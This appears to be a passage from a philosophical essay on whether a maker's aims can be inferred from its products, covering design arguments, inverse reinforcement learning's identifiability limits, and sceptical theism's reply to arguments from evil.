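Sober concludes that the likelihood of design is unknown, not that it is low, so the observation favours neither side. Lutz (2025), in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, defends a similar standard. Following A. J. Ayer and Sober, he thinks we should ask what a theory implies about observations, whereas Karl Popper asked what effect observations could have on the theory. Intelligent design does not specify who the designer was, so it implies nothing about observations and is untestable. Creationism does have implications, and the evidence counts against it unless its defenders protect it by changing other theories, in which case it also becomes untestable. Lutz allows that an untestable idea can guide people towards a testable one, but says that supporters of intelligent design would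 first have to specify the designer.

*Likelihood Arguments for Design* (2017), a set of notes on a book by the philosopher Benjamin Jantzen, points out that a naturalist also needs assumptions, about natural laws and the early earth, before "natural causes" gives any probability to an eye. Jantzen infers that the real dispute is about which hypotheses we should allow into the comparison, and that likelihoods cannot settle it. He is right that both sides must add assumptions, but the naturalist's are easier to support. Biologists can measure mutation rates and watch selection operate in bacteria, whereas if we know a designer only through the eye, we have nothing else to measure.

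How precisely we describe the observation also matters. A visitor walks into a casino and sees someone roll a double six. Supposing that there were many rolls helps explain why a double six came up at some time that evening, since 25 rolls make one slightly more likely than not. It doesn't help explain why this roll was a double six, because the probability of that is 1 in 36 however many rolls there were. Sober used this distinction against Hume's suggestion that matter, shuffled for long enough, would eventually fall into a stable order. Such shuffling might make some adaptation probable, but not this eye. Jantzen answers that defenders of design usually appeal to adaptation in general. He adds that design does no better with particular cases, because the bare claim that a god exists does not explain why that god would give an animal this eye. Explaining a more precisely described product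 therefore requires more specific assumptions about its maker's goals.

### Reading the goals off the product

Sober objects that using the eye to fill in the weights begs the question. The reasoning is that the eye sees, so its designer must have wanted something that sees and must have been able to make it. This works out the designer's goals by assuming there was a designer, which the comparison was supposed to test.

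Sober illustrates the mistake with a parody in which electricity made the eye. The parody assumes that electricity would make an eye with these features rather than some other object, and the only evidence for this assumption is the eye itself. With the assumption added, the electricity hypothesis gives every feature of the eye a probability of one, and so would a hypothesis about wind or moonlight. Any hypothesis can be made to fit perfectly this way, so the fit is no reason to believe it. Sober adds that even when a product has a real designer, it does not show how probable the designer's plan made it. A potter who wanted a flat plate may get a warped one, and an observer who inferred the goal from the plate would wrongly conclude that the potter wanted it warped.

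The charge of circularity has less force if we already know that somebody made the thing. An excavator who is sure that people made a narrow-necked vessel can use its neck to infer what it held without begging the question. But the prior weights we give to possible goals matter just as much here. Suppose that someone designed the eye. If the designer wanted animals to see, the eye's features have probability 0.5, as before. If the designer wanted exactly this arrangement of tissue for its own sake, they have probability one, so the eye itself favours the second goal by two to one. We dismiss that goal because we think hardly any maker would want such a thing, but we did not get this belief about makers from the eye. We can construct such a goal for any product, and an observer who knows nothing about makers cannot rule it out. The view therefore still has force against inferences about aims,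 even after its opponents have established that there was a designer.

### The warehouse and the radio signal

The biologist and former aircraft engineer John Maynard Smith gave an apparent counterexample to Sober's claim that we need to know a designer's goals to tell that something was designed. Engineers examining a warehouse of German machines can see at once that someone designed them, even though they don't know what the machines are for.

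Sober answers that the engineers know a great deal about the makers. Germans are human beings, and human beings cut metal, fasten it with bolts and build machines for all sorts of reasons. The engineers can judge that human design makes such objects far more probable than chance does without knowing which reason applied. In terms of the sum, they know that the total is fairly large without knowing which term contributes most to it. Detecting design therefore takes less knowledge of the maker than inferring the maker's aims does, but the case doesn't support the idea that we could detect design with no such knowledge.

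The search for extraterrestrial intelligence is a harder test, because nobody has met the makers. Astronomers look for narrow-band radio signals, which concentrate their power in a tiny range of frequencies. Known natural sources spread theirs over at least hundreds of hertz, while a transmitter can keep within a few. A signal that narrow would attract interest even if it contained no message. We use astrophysics to estimate how likely it would be under natural causes. To estimate how likely it would be under design, we rely partly on our own use of radio and partly on physics that would apply to any sender, since a narrow signal stands out from background noise at a greater distance for the same power. The physics is important because it concerns what works, whatever human beings happen to be like.

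The astronomers still have to assume that some civilisations use radio. The inference can hold even if that assumption is quite doubtful, but only if they are right that natural causes would almost never produce the signal. In 1967, Jocelyn Bell Burnell and Antony Hewish picked up very regular radio pulses, 1.3 seconds apart, and half-jokingly labelled the source LGM, for "little green men". It was a spinning neutron star, a kind of object that nobody had observed before. Even if astronomers found a genuine artificial signal, they could infer little from it about the senders' aims if it carried no message. A steady narrow tone might be a greeting, a navigation beacon or leakage from a radar.

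### The panda's thumb

Sober applies the same standard to arguments against a designer. Giant pandas strip the leaves from bamboo with an enlarged wrist bone that looks like a thumb, because their real first digit is already part of the paw. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Panda's Thumb* (1980) that such makeshift arrangements are the best evidence of evolution, since a sensible god would have made something better.

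Gould's claim that a designer would probably not have made the panda's thumb means that P(thumb | design) is low. He could know that only if he knew what a designer would want for pandas. Perhaps the designer wanted pandas to eat slowly, enjoyed reusing old parts, or had no interest in efficiency. The same objection applies to Paley's assumption that a designer would want good eyes. We therefore can't infer a designer from good design or rule one out because of poor design.

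Gould does have a good argument against a specified designer. If someone claims that a highly skilled engineer made the panda and wanted it to handle bamboo as efficiently as possible, the thumb counts against that claim. The thumb is also what we might expect if selection had to work with the bones the panda's ancestors already had. So Gould can say that the thumb favours natural selection over the efficient engineer, but not over designers in general. The same limit applies to Yudkowsky's argument from the ichneumon wasps.

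### Frequencies from known agents

In *Testability, Likelihoods, and Design* (2004), Lydia McGrew replied to Sober that we can often estimate how probable an observation would be given design without knowing anything about the designer's motives. If known agents produce a certain kind of thing with a certain frequency, that frequency can serve as the likelihood.

Suppose a surveyor finds twenty stones on an uninhabited island, evenly spaced in a straight line. Suppose also that, on other islands, one in fifty of the stone arrangements made by people is a line like this, compared with one in a million of those made by natural processes. The line then favours people over nature by 20,000 to 1, even if the surveyor has no idea whether people lay out such lines as boundaries, as memorials or for a game.

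This is a good reply, and it is consistent with Sober's equation. The frequency of one in fifty already reflects people's goals and abilities, weighted by how common they are. The surveyor found this total by counting and doesn't need the separate terms. McGrew therefore seems right that we can detect the work of familiar makers without knowing their motives.

The surveyor does need the maker to belong to the group that the frequency came from. Counts of what people do with stones support the conclusion that a person laid out the line. They support a conclusion about another kind of agent only if that agent treats stones roughly as people do, which is the doubt Philo raised about frogs and plants. All the agents we have counted so far have ordinary abilities. A much more capable maker may do things that never appear in the sample, or do common things that people have no use for, and we can't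 tell from the frequencies how often.

They also reveal little about aims. To find out what the line was for, the surveyor would need separate frequencies for boundaries, memorials and games. To get those, somebody would have had to ask the people who made such lines, read their records, or watch how they used the lines. McGrew's reply was meant to work without that knowledge of motives.

### Unification as the test

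Maarten Boudry and Bert Leuridan argued in 2011 that Sober's demand for independent evidence is too strong, because it would rule out everyday reasoning that is plainly sound. Suppose a woman comes home to find her desk forced open and a single letter missing. She concludes that somebody wanted the letter, inferring the burglar's aim from the scene without knowing anything about this particular burglar. Sober could rightly answer that she knows a lot about people in general, including that they sometimes want letters. But he would then be conceding that fairly general knowledge can be enough when combined with evidence from the scene.

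Boudry and Leuridan think we should judge an assumption about a maker by how well it unifies the facts, that is, how many separate observations it explains without additions. By this standard, the design argument in biology can be tested, and it fails. One set of goals might explain the eye, but *Likelihood Arguments for Design* mentions parasites that grow in the eye and destroy it. Explaining them would take a second set of goals, or a special reason why the same designer wanted both. Natural selection explains eyes and parasites by the same principle. Boudry and Leuridan also defend arguments from imperfection like Gould's, which Sober rejects.

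Probability theory gives this test some support. Suppose an observer guesses a maker's aim from one product and then examines ten more. The guessed aim gives each new observation a probability of 0.5, while a rival aim gives each one 0.05. If the observations are independent given the aim, together they favour the guess by ten billion to one. Even if the guess started out a million times less probable than its rival, it would end up ten thousand times more probable. With that much evidence, the observer hardly needs to know the starting probabilities. This reasoning is not circular, because the observer guessed the aim from the first product and the guess could have failed on any of the others. The electricity hypothesis could never fail, since its defenders would infer what electricity does from each new object.

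Tailor-made goals are harder to rule out. A maker who wanted exactly these ten products would have been certain to produce them, so that goal fits them about a thousand times (2 to the power of 10) better than the guessed aim does. But if each product could have taken twenty forms, there are about ten trillion possible lists of ten, and before looking we had no reason to expect this list more than any other. If we divide the probability of all such goals evenly among the lists, each goal gets so little that the guessed aim is still far more probable, unless it started out billions of times less probable than all the tailor-made goals combined. Dividing the probability evenly is still an assumption about makers, but a much milder one than assuming that they want animals to see.

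For detecting design, this is the better of the two replies when the maker is unfamiliar, because it does not require a sample of similar makers. It does require many products, and hypotheses definite enough to predict the next one. It is also more useful than McGrew's for inferring aims, since a single aim that keeps predicting new products correctly has an advantage over a collection of separate aims. But unification gives no way to choose between two aims that always predict the same products, just as watching the balls fall in Sober's toy cannot show whether it sorts them by size or by colour.

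## The view that aims can be recovered only up to a set of alternatives

On the third of the four views, every inference about aims ends with a set of alternatives that fit the evidence equally well. Observers can rule out many aims and can often describe mathematically exactly which ones remain, but more evidence of the same kind will not reduce them to one. The best support for this view comes from a branch of machine learning in which researchers have proved which aims an observer can and cannot tell apart by studying behaviour.

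### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer defines a machine's aims with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, though economists had been inferring preferences from sequences of choices since at least the 1980s.

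The methods can be useful on a very large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The function captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

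In the usual set-up, an agent in some state chooses an action, which leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. The agent discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its value, and a reward two steps later counts for 0.81. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every state. The observer knows the policy, the discount factor and the effects of each action, and has to find the reward function. The observer therefore has much more evidence than an archaeologist, who rarely sees a maker at work.

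### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

Many reward functions usually fit the same policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that Ng and Russell acknowledged this in their first paper. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits every policy, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the fit unchanged, but this ambiguity is harmless because the agent still prefers the same things.

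*Potential shaping* is less harmless. Suppose Ada and Ben each walk from home to the market, either directly or by way of a well, and both have a discount factor of 0.9.

| | Home to market | Home to well | Well to market | Total by way of the well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 |
| Ben | 5 | −7 | 14 | −7 + 0.9 × 14 = 5.6 |

Ada and Ben both go by way of the well, because 5.6 is more than 5. Nobody could learn from their routes that Ada enjoys both parts of the walk, while Ben hates the road to the well and loves the road from there to the market.

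We can produce Ben's rewards from Ada's by giving each place *s* a number Φ(*s*) and changing the reward for every step from *s* to *s′* as follows, where γ is the discount factor:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

In effect, the walker receives the number for a place on arriving and gives it back on leaving. With discounting, the two amounts cancel, so the ranking of routes stays the same. Here Φ is −10 at the well and zero elsewhere. Any other number for the well would also work, so infinitely many reward functions fit the same walk.

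Changing the environment can separate some of these alternatives. If floods closed both roads into the market and staying at home were worth nothing, Ada would still walk to the well and Ben would stay at home. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that combining behaviour from several environments reduces the ambiguity. Dropping a large green ball into Sober's toy is the same remedy and requires the same access to the maker.

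Even adding a constant to every reward can change Ada's choice. If we subtract 3 from each of her rewards, the direct road is worth 2 and the way by the well is worth −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, so she would take the direct road. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that a constant is harmless only if the number of steps is fixed or otherwise controlled. The review also warns that a reward function fitted to incomplete data can reflect facts unrelated to aims. For example, a driver who avoids a toll road may dislike it or may not know that it exists.

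Chance creates a further ambiguity. If an action always leads to one of two outcomes with fixed odds, only their average reward affects the agent's choices, so its behaviour does not reveal how much it likes each one. Behaviour also reveals nothing about the rewards in states that the agent never reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a common model of noisy choice in a fixed environment, the only remaining ambiguities are potential shaping and changes to the rewards in unreached states.

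That model is usually called *Boltzmann rationality*. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), so better actions are more likely and nearly equal ones get nearly equal chances. The number β measures how consistently the agent picks the best action. This noise helps the observer, because an agent that sometimes takes the second-best action shows how close the top two are in value, while one that always acts optimally shows only which action is best. An observer who has the right model can learn from a Boltzmann-rational agent how it ranks every possible policy in that environment, including policies it never follows.

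Researchers who need a single answer add a normalisation, an assumption that selects one reward function from the set. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes one used in econometrics and another used in machine learning. A normalisation makes the calculation work, but it is not evidence that the agent has the selected reward function.

We can also measure in bits how far behaviour narrows down the possible aims. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines *goal revelation* as the observer's uncertainty about the goal before seeing what happened minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The variety of behaviour limits how much the observer can learn, however many goals there are. Suppose that an agent has one of eight equally probable goals, which is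 three bits of uncertainty. If four of the goals lead to one course of action and four to another, the observer can learn at most one bit and will still have four candidates.

Their analysis also shows that an observer can infer an aim from a failed attempt if they know how the attempt went wrong. If someone secretly rearranges the keys on a keyboard, the typist produces nonsense, but an observer who knows the new arrangement can still read what the typist meant. Likewise, an observer who knew how Sober's potter goes wrong could infer the intended flat plate from the warped one.

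### Inference from a single state

People usually find a product without its creator, so *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) examines what a robot could infer from a single state of a room where someone has been living. If the occupant, Alice, had not cared about a vase in the middle of the floor, she might well have knocked it over by now, so the intact vase suggests that she did care.

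To turn this into a calculation, they consider everything that could have happened before the robot arrived:

p(state | reward) = Σ p(past | reward)

For each candidate reward function, the algorithm considers every past that ends in the observed state, where a past is a complete sequence of states and actions. It calculates how probable each past would be if Alice were Boltzmann-rational and had those rewards, then adds up these probabilities. It selects the reward function that makes the observed room most probable, after allowing for a prior.

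Suppose Alice has two equally short routes across the room, and one goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about vases, she takes each route half the time, so the vase has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten crossings. If she cares a lot, it almost certainly survives. An intact vase is therefore about a thousand times more likely if she cares a lot than if she doesn't care. But if neither route goes near the vase, it survives whether or not she cares, so its survival is no evidence either way.

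Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated grid worlds. In one, they told the robot to reach a purple door without mentioning the vase in its way, and it walked round the vase. In another, a toy train ran along a track. The robot avoided stepping on the train but gave no weight to its position, since the train would have moved whatever Alice wanted. A comparison robot, penalized for any change to the original scene, immediately broke the train, which kept it in the same place. In a third world, the robot had no instructions, but there were two apples in a basket near some trees, and it began to harvest apples.

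A fourth world contained a running train and one of the original two batteries. The robot used the last battery to keep the train going, as Alice would have wanted. But the algorithm had concluded both that she liked the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because a dislike of batteries explains a missing battery almost as well as a desire for a running train does.

The algorithm failed in a room where the vase was far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her destination. It gave almost no weight to breaking vases, so the robot broke this one on its way to a different door. The algorithm's reasoning was still correct. Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so its survival was no evidence of whether she cared about vases.

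When the researchers withheld Alice's starting point, the robot avoided the vase. The algorithm had to account for the possibility that she had started at the purple door, in which case her shortest route would have gone through the vase. The robot behaved better with less information, but this was partly luck, because the evidence that Alice cared about the vase came from chances to break it that she might have had but in fact did not.

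The observer also has to know roughly how long the maker worked. If the algorithm assumed that Alice had acted for only a step or two, it could infer little, because a couple of actions could serve many aims. If it assumed a hundred steps, it inferred from the two apples in the basket that she hardly wanted apples, since she could have picked many more. It still inferred what she wanted to avoid, because a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence of care.

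These worlds were tiny, the robot was given the effects of every action, and the researchers had chosen by hand which features a reward could depend on. Two years later, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots with continuous movements. Listing every possible past was no longer feasible, so the researchers trained a model to simulate events backwards from the observed state. From a single snapshot of a cheetah-like robot balancing on its front leg, including the speeds of its joints, their system could learn how to get into that position and balance there.

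They still had to restrict the possible aims. They explain that if the system could choose any reward function, it might simply reward being in exactly the observed state, which is the tailor-made goal again. To avoid this, they had the system first learn a set of features from other data, then allowed only rewards that were weighted sums of those features.

A state can also fall short of its maker's own standards. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so it is hard to infer how clean he would like it to be. Conversely, Shah and colleagues note that their algorithm would miss our preference for oxygen in the atmosphere, because nobody put it there for us.

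### Any behaviour fits any aim

Bob's mess could mean that he likes mess or that he fails to act on a liking for order. To decide which, an observer needs to know how Bob's aims lead to his behaviour. A *planner* is the rule, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour. In all the inferences so far, the observer assumed a planner and inferred only the reward function. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens if the observer has to infer both.

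Their central theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner links the two. The proof is very short:

1. Take any policy, meaning a complete list of what a person does in every situation, and any reward function.
2. A planner is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Nothing in this definition requires the rule to be sensible.
3. Consider the planner that returns the chosen policy whatever reward function we give it.
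4. If we give it the chosen reward function, it returns the chosen policy, so the two fit together.

Suppose that a woman always picks tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three accounts fit.

| Account | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and fond of tea | 1 | 0 | Picks the drink with the higher reward |
| Perverse and fond of coffee | 0 | 1 | Picks the drink with the lower reward |
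| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks tea by rote |

Watching her in more cafés won't help, since all three accounts predict tea every time. If we ask her, she may say that she prefers tea, but speaking is also behaviour, and a perverse planner could make her say the opposite of what she wants. If she pays extra for tea, we can keep the perverse account by adding that she dislikes having money and is just as bad at getting rid of it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to observe.

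The planner in the proof ignores the reward function, so it hardly makes sense to call that reward function the person's aim. The same objection applies to the account on which she picks tea by rote. It does not rule out the perverse account, because the planner in that account does respond to rewards and would choose coffee if she came to prefer tea.

The accounts disagree about what would be good for her. A host who wants to please her should serve tea if the first account is right and coffee if the second is right, and if the third is right it makes no difference. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever someone acting on her behalf does, there is some reward function that fits her behaviour and under which the resulting loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

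To calculate how probable her behaviour is given a reward function, we have to average over planners, weighting each by its probability. Without those weights, which resemble the quantity missing from Sober's sum over goals and abilities, the likelihood is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

### Why the simplest account does not help

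A natural response is to prefer the simplest account, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well. The perverse tea-drinker, for example, seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Under the usual prior based on program length, each extra bit halves an account's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable.

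Whatever the simplest account of all of a person's behavior is, running its planner on its reward function gives her full policy. With a few more instructions, the same program can output either a planner that follows this policy by rote, paired with a reward of zero, or a rational planner, paired with a reward for doing whatever she does. Both of these empty accounts are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one.

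The perverse account is also simple. We can get it from a reasonable account by reversing the reward function and having the planner reverse it back, which adds little more than two minus signs. We can therefore hardly use simplicity to distinguish a person's real aims from their exact opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with good reason, that any account we would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the empty ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete record of behaviour would include every such price, but not which part of each price was a mistake. A reasonable account has to add that information. People from different cultures disagree about what counts as a mistake, and even one person's view of it varies between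 occasions.

The argument depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language. In a contrived language, the correct account could be a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the empty accounts run about as fast as the behaviour they reproduce. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard bad accounts, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other bad accounts to replace them. The argument about minus signs seems the strongest part of the case because it doesn't require guessing how complex people's real aims are.

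Looking inside the agent may help us infer its aims when its behaviour fits more than one. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with an excellent hand who stays in against a confident opponent. She may be staying in because she wants his money and expects to win with her cards, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and expects to lose because he is confident. If we could read the procedure she follows, we could see whether she estimated her chances from her cards or from his manner. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

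Their own solution is to use *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward function, the planner or both that observation alone cannot establish. One example is the assumption that people usually choose what they like better, which would be enough to rule out the perverse tea-drinker.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Nobody has a perfect model of how people turn aims into behaviour, so it matters how accurate the model has to be. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in reverse order. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

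Some errors are harmless. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational drinker picks tea over coffee nine times in ten. An observer who assumes that β is 1 will infer that tea is worth 2.2 more to her than coffee, while one who assumes that β is 2 will infer a difference of 1.1. Both will conclude that she prefers tea. More generally, any error about β leaves the inferred ranking of policies unchanged.

Errors about discounting are more serious. Skalse and Abate proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can leave the inferred reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one. In the walk to the market, suppose the observer believes that Ada's discount factor is 0.9 when it is really 0.899. A reward function with −898 for the road to the well and 1,004 for the road on to the market then seems to fit her behaviour, since −898 + 0.9 × 1,004 = 5.6, which is more than the 5 for the direct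 road. But with her real discount factor the total is only about 4.6, so somebody with those rewards would take the direct road. The observer could therefore attribute aims to Ada that the direct road would serve better than the route she chose.

Those rewards look absurdly large, but ruling out large numbers would not help, because dividing every reward by a thousand would not change any choice. The observer would instead have to assume that people don't have strong likes and dislikes that almost exactly cancel. That is plausible for a person out walking, but it is another normative assumption.

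Errors about the environment can do the same damage. An observer might believe the ground is so slippery that a walker who steps right is equally likely to land straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Rewards of 1 for each landing place average 1, but so do rewards of −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each of the others, so the observer cannot tell which set is correct. If the ground is actually firm, the walker always lands straight to the right, and the observer may conclude that he receives −1 for every step. According to Skalse and Abate's theorem, a mistake of any size about how actions lead to outcomes can produce an error of at least 0.5.

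Slight errors in recording behaviour can matter too. A woman who picks tea 50.1 per cent of the time and one who picks it 49.9 per cent of the time have opposite preferences, but they behave almost identically. Requiring every reward function to have a minimum size does not solve this, because a function can contain large rewards that cancel out and leave only a very weak preference.

These worst-case results show that no guarantee is possible without further assumptions, but they don't show that observers usually make large errors. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the set of plausible reward functions, or asking how probable a large error is, might give more encouraging results. Their longer paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that better models reduce them.

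Whether a set of alternatives is enough also depends on the purpose of the inference. The people who improved Google Maps routes needed rewards that led to good recommendations on ordinary roads, so any reward that ranked those routes correctly would do. Someone who wants to know whether a traveller resembles Ada or Ben needs more than a correct ranking of routes.

### Aims and beliefs together

An agent's choices also depend on its beliefs, so if we know its aims, we can often work out its beliefs from its behaviour. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates this with an agent that must choose between two treatments. One works only on patients who carry a certain marker, and the other only on patients who don't. The experimenter varies the proportion of carriers, tells the agent what it is, and watches which treatment the agent chooses. If the agent wants only to cure as many people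 as possible, and it switches to the treatment for carriers when they make up a quarter of the patients, it must believe that this treatment is three times as effective in carriers as the other is in non-carriers, because non-carriers then outnumber carriers three to one.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt generalised this method. An observer who knows an agent's aims can recover the agent's causal model of the relevant parts of the world from its choices, if the agent performs nearly perfectly under a wide enough range of changes to its environment.

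The method fails if the aims are also unknown. An agent that believes both treatments are equally effective but cares three times as much about carriers would switch at the same point. Levine notes that behaviour cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world without further assumptions. The ancient vessels present the same difficulty, since each proposed aim is paired with different beliefs about copper.

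*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives which actions an agent might take in new circumstances, given all the world models that fit its past behaviour, without trying to choose between them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof from 2025 that differences between an agent's model of the world and the world itself strictly limit what we can infer about the agent's goals.

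### How people read one another

People regularly infer one another's aims, usually well enough to cooperate. A guest who sees the host shivering closes the window without wondering whether the host is sitting in the draught to get warm. Everyday experience would refute the theorem if it ruled out such inferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that their theorem applies to human observers too. People often agree about what someone wants, and even about when someone is behaving irrationally. Observation and a preference for simpler explanations can't produce that agreement, so people must share further assumptions. Most of us assume, for example, that people tend to choose what they like, that wincing means something has gone wrong, that sincere statements about wants are roughly true, and that tired or hurried people make more mistakes.

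People's agreement on these assumptions does not show that they are true, but we have good reason to trust them when the maker is human. Each of us can observe our own planning from the inside, and other people have similar bodies and brains with the same evolutionary history. We therefore know something about human makers independently of what they made, the kind of knowledge Hume's Philo demanded when he warned against reasoning from frogs to people.

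Researchers have also proposed getting this knowledge by treating human biases as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time and energy, which would give some planners a higher prior probability than others. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They add that it assumes human aims are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false.

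Another approach is to learn the planner from agents whose aims we already know. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them, so that it learns the connection instead of assuming it. Like McGrew's frequencies, these examples are a guide only to agents that resemble those in the sample, and someone must first find out what the sampled agents wanted.

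## The view that a far superior maker's reasons are beyond our judgement

People can work out one another's aims because they are so alike. A maker that knew vastly more than we do might act for reasons we couldn't discover, or even follow if someone explained them. The last of the four views is that we therefore can't judge such a maker's aims by whether its work makes sense to us. The longest-running debate about this concerns God. Theists traditionally believe that the world's maker is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, but much suffering seems to serve no purpose.

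Philosophers of religion call this view *sceptical theism*. The name is a little misleading because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* explains, atheists can accept the view too. Its defenders claim that even if God existed, we shouldn't expect to predict all of God's plans, and that this greatly weakens any argument that the evil we see is evidence against God's existence.

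### Rowe's fawn

In 1979, the philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that suffers terrible burns in a forest fire started by lightning and lies in agony for five days before it dies. Fawns have no free will to misuse, and the suffering doesn't improve the fawn's character, so two of the usual explanations for why God permits evil don't apply. Rowe called an evil pointless if God could have prevented it without losing some greater good or having to permit something at least as bad. He restated his argument in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil* (2006):

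1. Probably, there are pointless evils, such as the fawn's suffering.
2. If God exists, there are no pointless evils.
3. So, probably, God does not exist.

Most of Rowe's opponents accepted his second premise. They attacked his argument for the first, which was that nobody can think of a good that would justify the suffering.

The maker's power makes this argument stronger. A vet may let an animal suffer because the morphine has run out, but an all-powerful maker has no such limits. It would have to permit the suffering only if some good logically could not exist without it. Rowe asks what good could require five days of agony rather than four, or rather than an instant death. Still, he allows that someone with strong independent reasons to believe in God could reasonably conclude that an unknown good justified the suffering.

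### Wykstra's condition

Stephen Wykstra replied to Rowe's argument in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering* (1984). He pointed out that if you look into a garage and see no dog, you can conclude that there is no dog, but you can't conclude that there are no fleas just because you see none. He proposed a general condition called CORNEA, for "condition of reasonable epistemic access". In the wording that *Evidential Arguments from Evil* quotes, seeing no X entitles us to claim that there appears to be no X only if it is reasonable to believe that we would probably have access to X if it were there.

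We can express the difference between the dog and the fleas in likelihoods. Suppose you would overlook a dog one time in 50 and fleas 99 times in 100.

| | Chance of seeing none if present | Chance of seeing none if absent | Support for absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.02 | 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Fleas | 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 to 1 |

Wykstra thought that God's reasons would be like fleas, which we can easily fail to see even when they are there. A baby can't understand why its parents let a doctor stick a needle in its arm, and God's understanding would exceed ours at least as much as the parents' exceeds the baby's. The more intelligent and capable the parents are, the more of their plans will concern a future that the baby can't yet imagine.

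Other sceptical theists compare us to a novice watching a chess grandmaster. The novice knows that the grandmaster wants to win, but can't see how a particular move helps, and some moves look like mistakes. We might likewise know which good God is aiming at but not why it requires the suffering we see.

These comparisons show how a wise and well-meaning agent's actions could look senseless to us, but not that an agent whose actions look senseless is wise or well-meaning. We know from other evidence that most parents love their children, and we know from the rules of chess that the grandmaster is trying to win. The novice can also see who wins and may eventually understand the moves, as grandmasters have come to understand some of a chess program's ideas.

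Wykstra's condition would rule out reasonable, ordinary predictions, because it requires the evidence to be different whenever the belief is false. If a nursery reports that a child has slept at nap time every day for three months, the parents can reasonably think the child is asleep at nap time today. But the record of the past three months would be the same if the child were awake. Wykstra and Timothy Perrine later restated the condition in terms of probability, saying that evidence can take someone from doubt to belief only if it is reasonable to think that the evidence would have a probability below 0.5 if the belief were false.

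### Many puzzling evils

Weak evidence can add up. Suppose each evil has a 0.8 chance of seeming pointless to us if God exists, and is certain to seem pointless if God doesn't. One such evil counts against God's existence by only 1.25 to 1, but twenty would count against it by about 87 to 1 if the cases were independent.

Perrine and Wykstra reply that the cases are not independent. Sunrises and sunsets rule out one version of the theory that the earth orbits the sun, in which the same side of the earth always faces the sun. However many we see, they are no evidence against the version in which the earth spins. Similarly, puzzling evils might rule out a God who always explains his reasons, but not one who usually keeps them hidden.

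How strongly puzzling evils count against God's existence depends on how likely a good God would be to hide the reasons for them. Suppose that God, if real, is equally likely to make nine reasons in ten plain or to hide them all. The probability of the first puzzling evil is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. The probability of twenty in a row is still about 0.5, because a God who hides every reason would make all twenty certain. So no number of puzzling evils can count against God's existence by more than 2 to 1. If the chance that God hides every reason were only one in a hundred, the limit would be 100 to 1.

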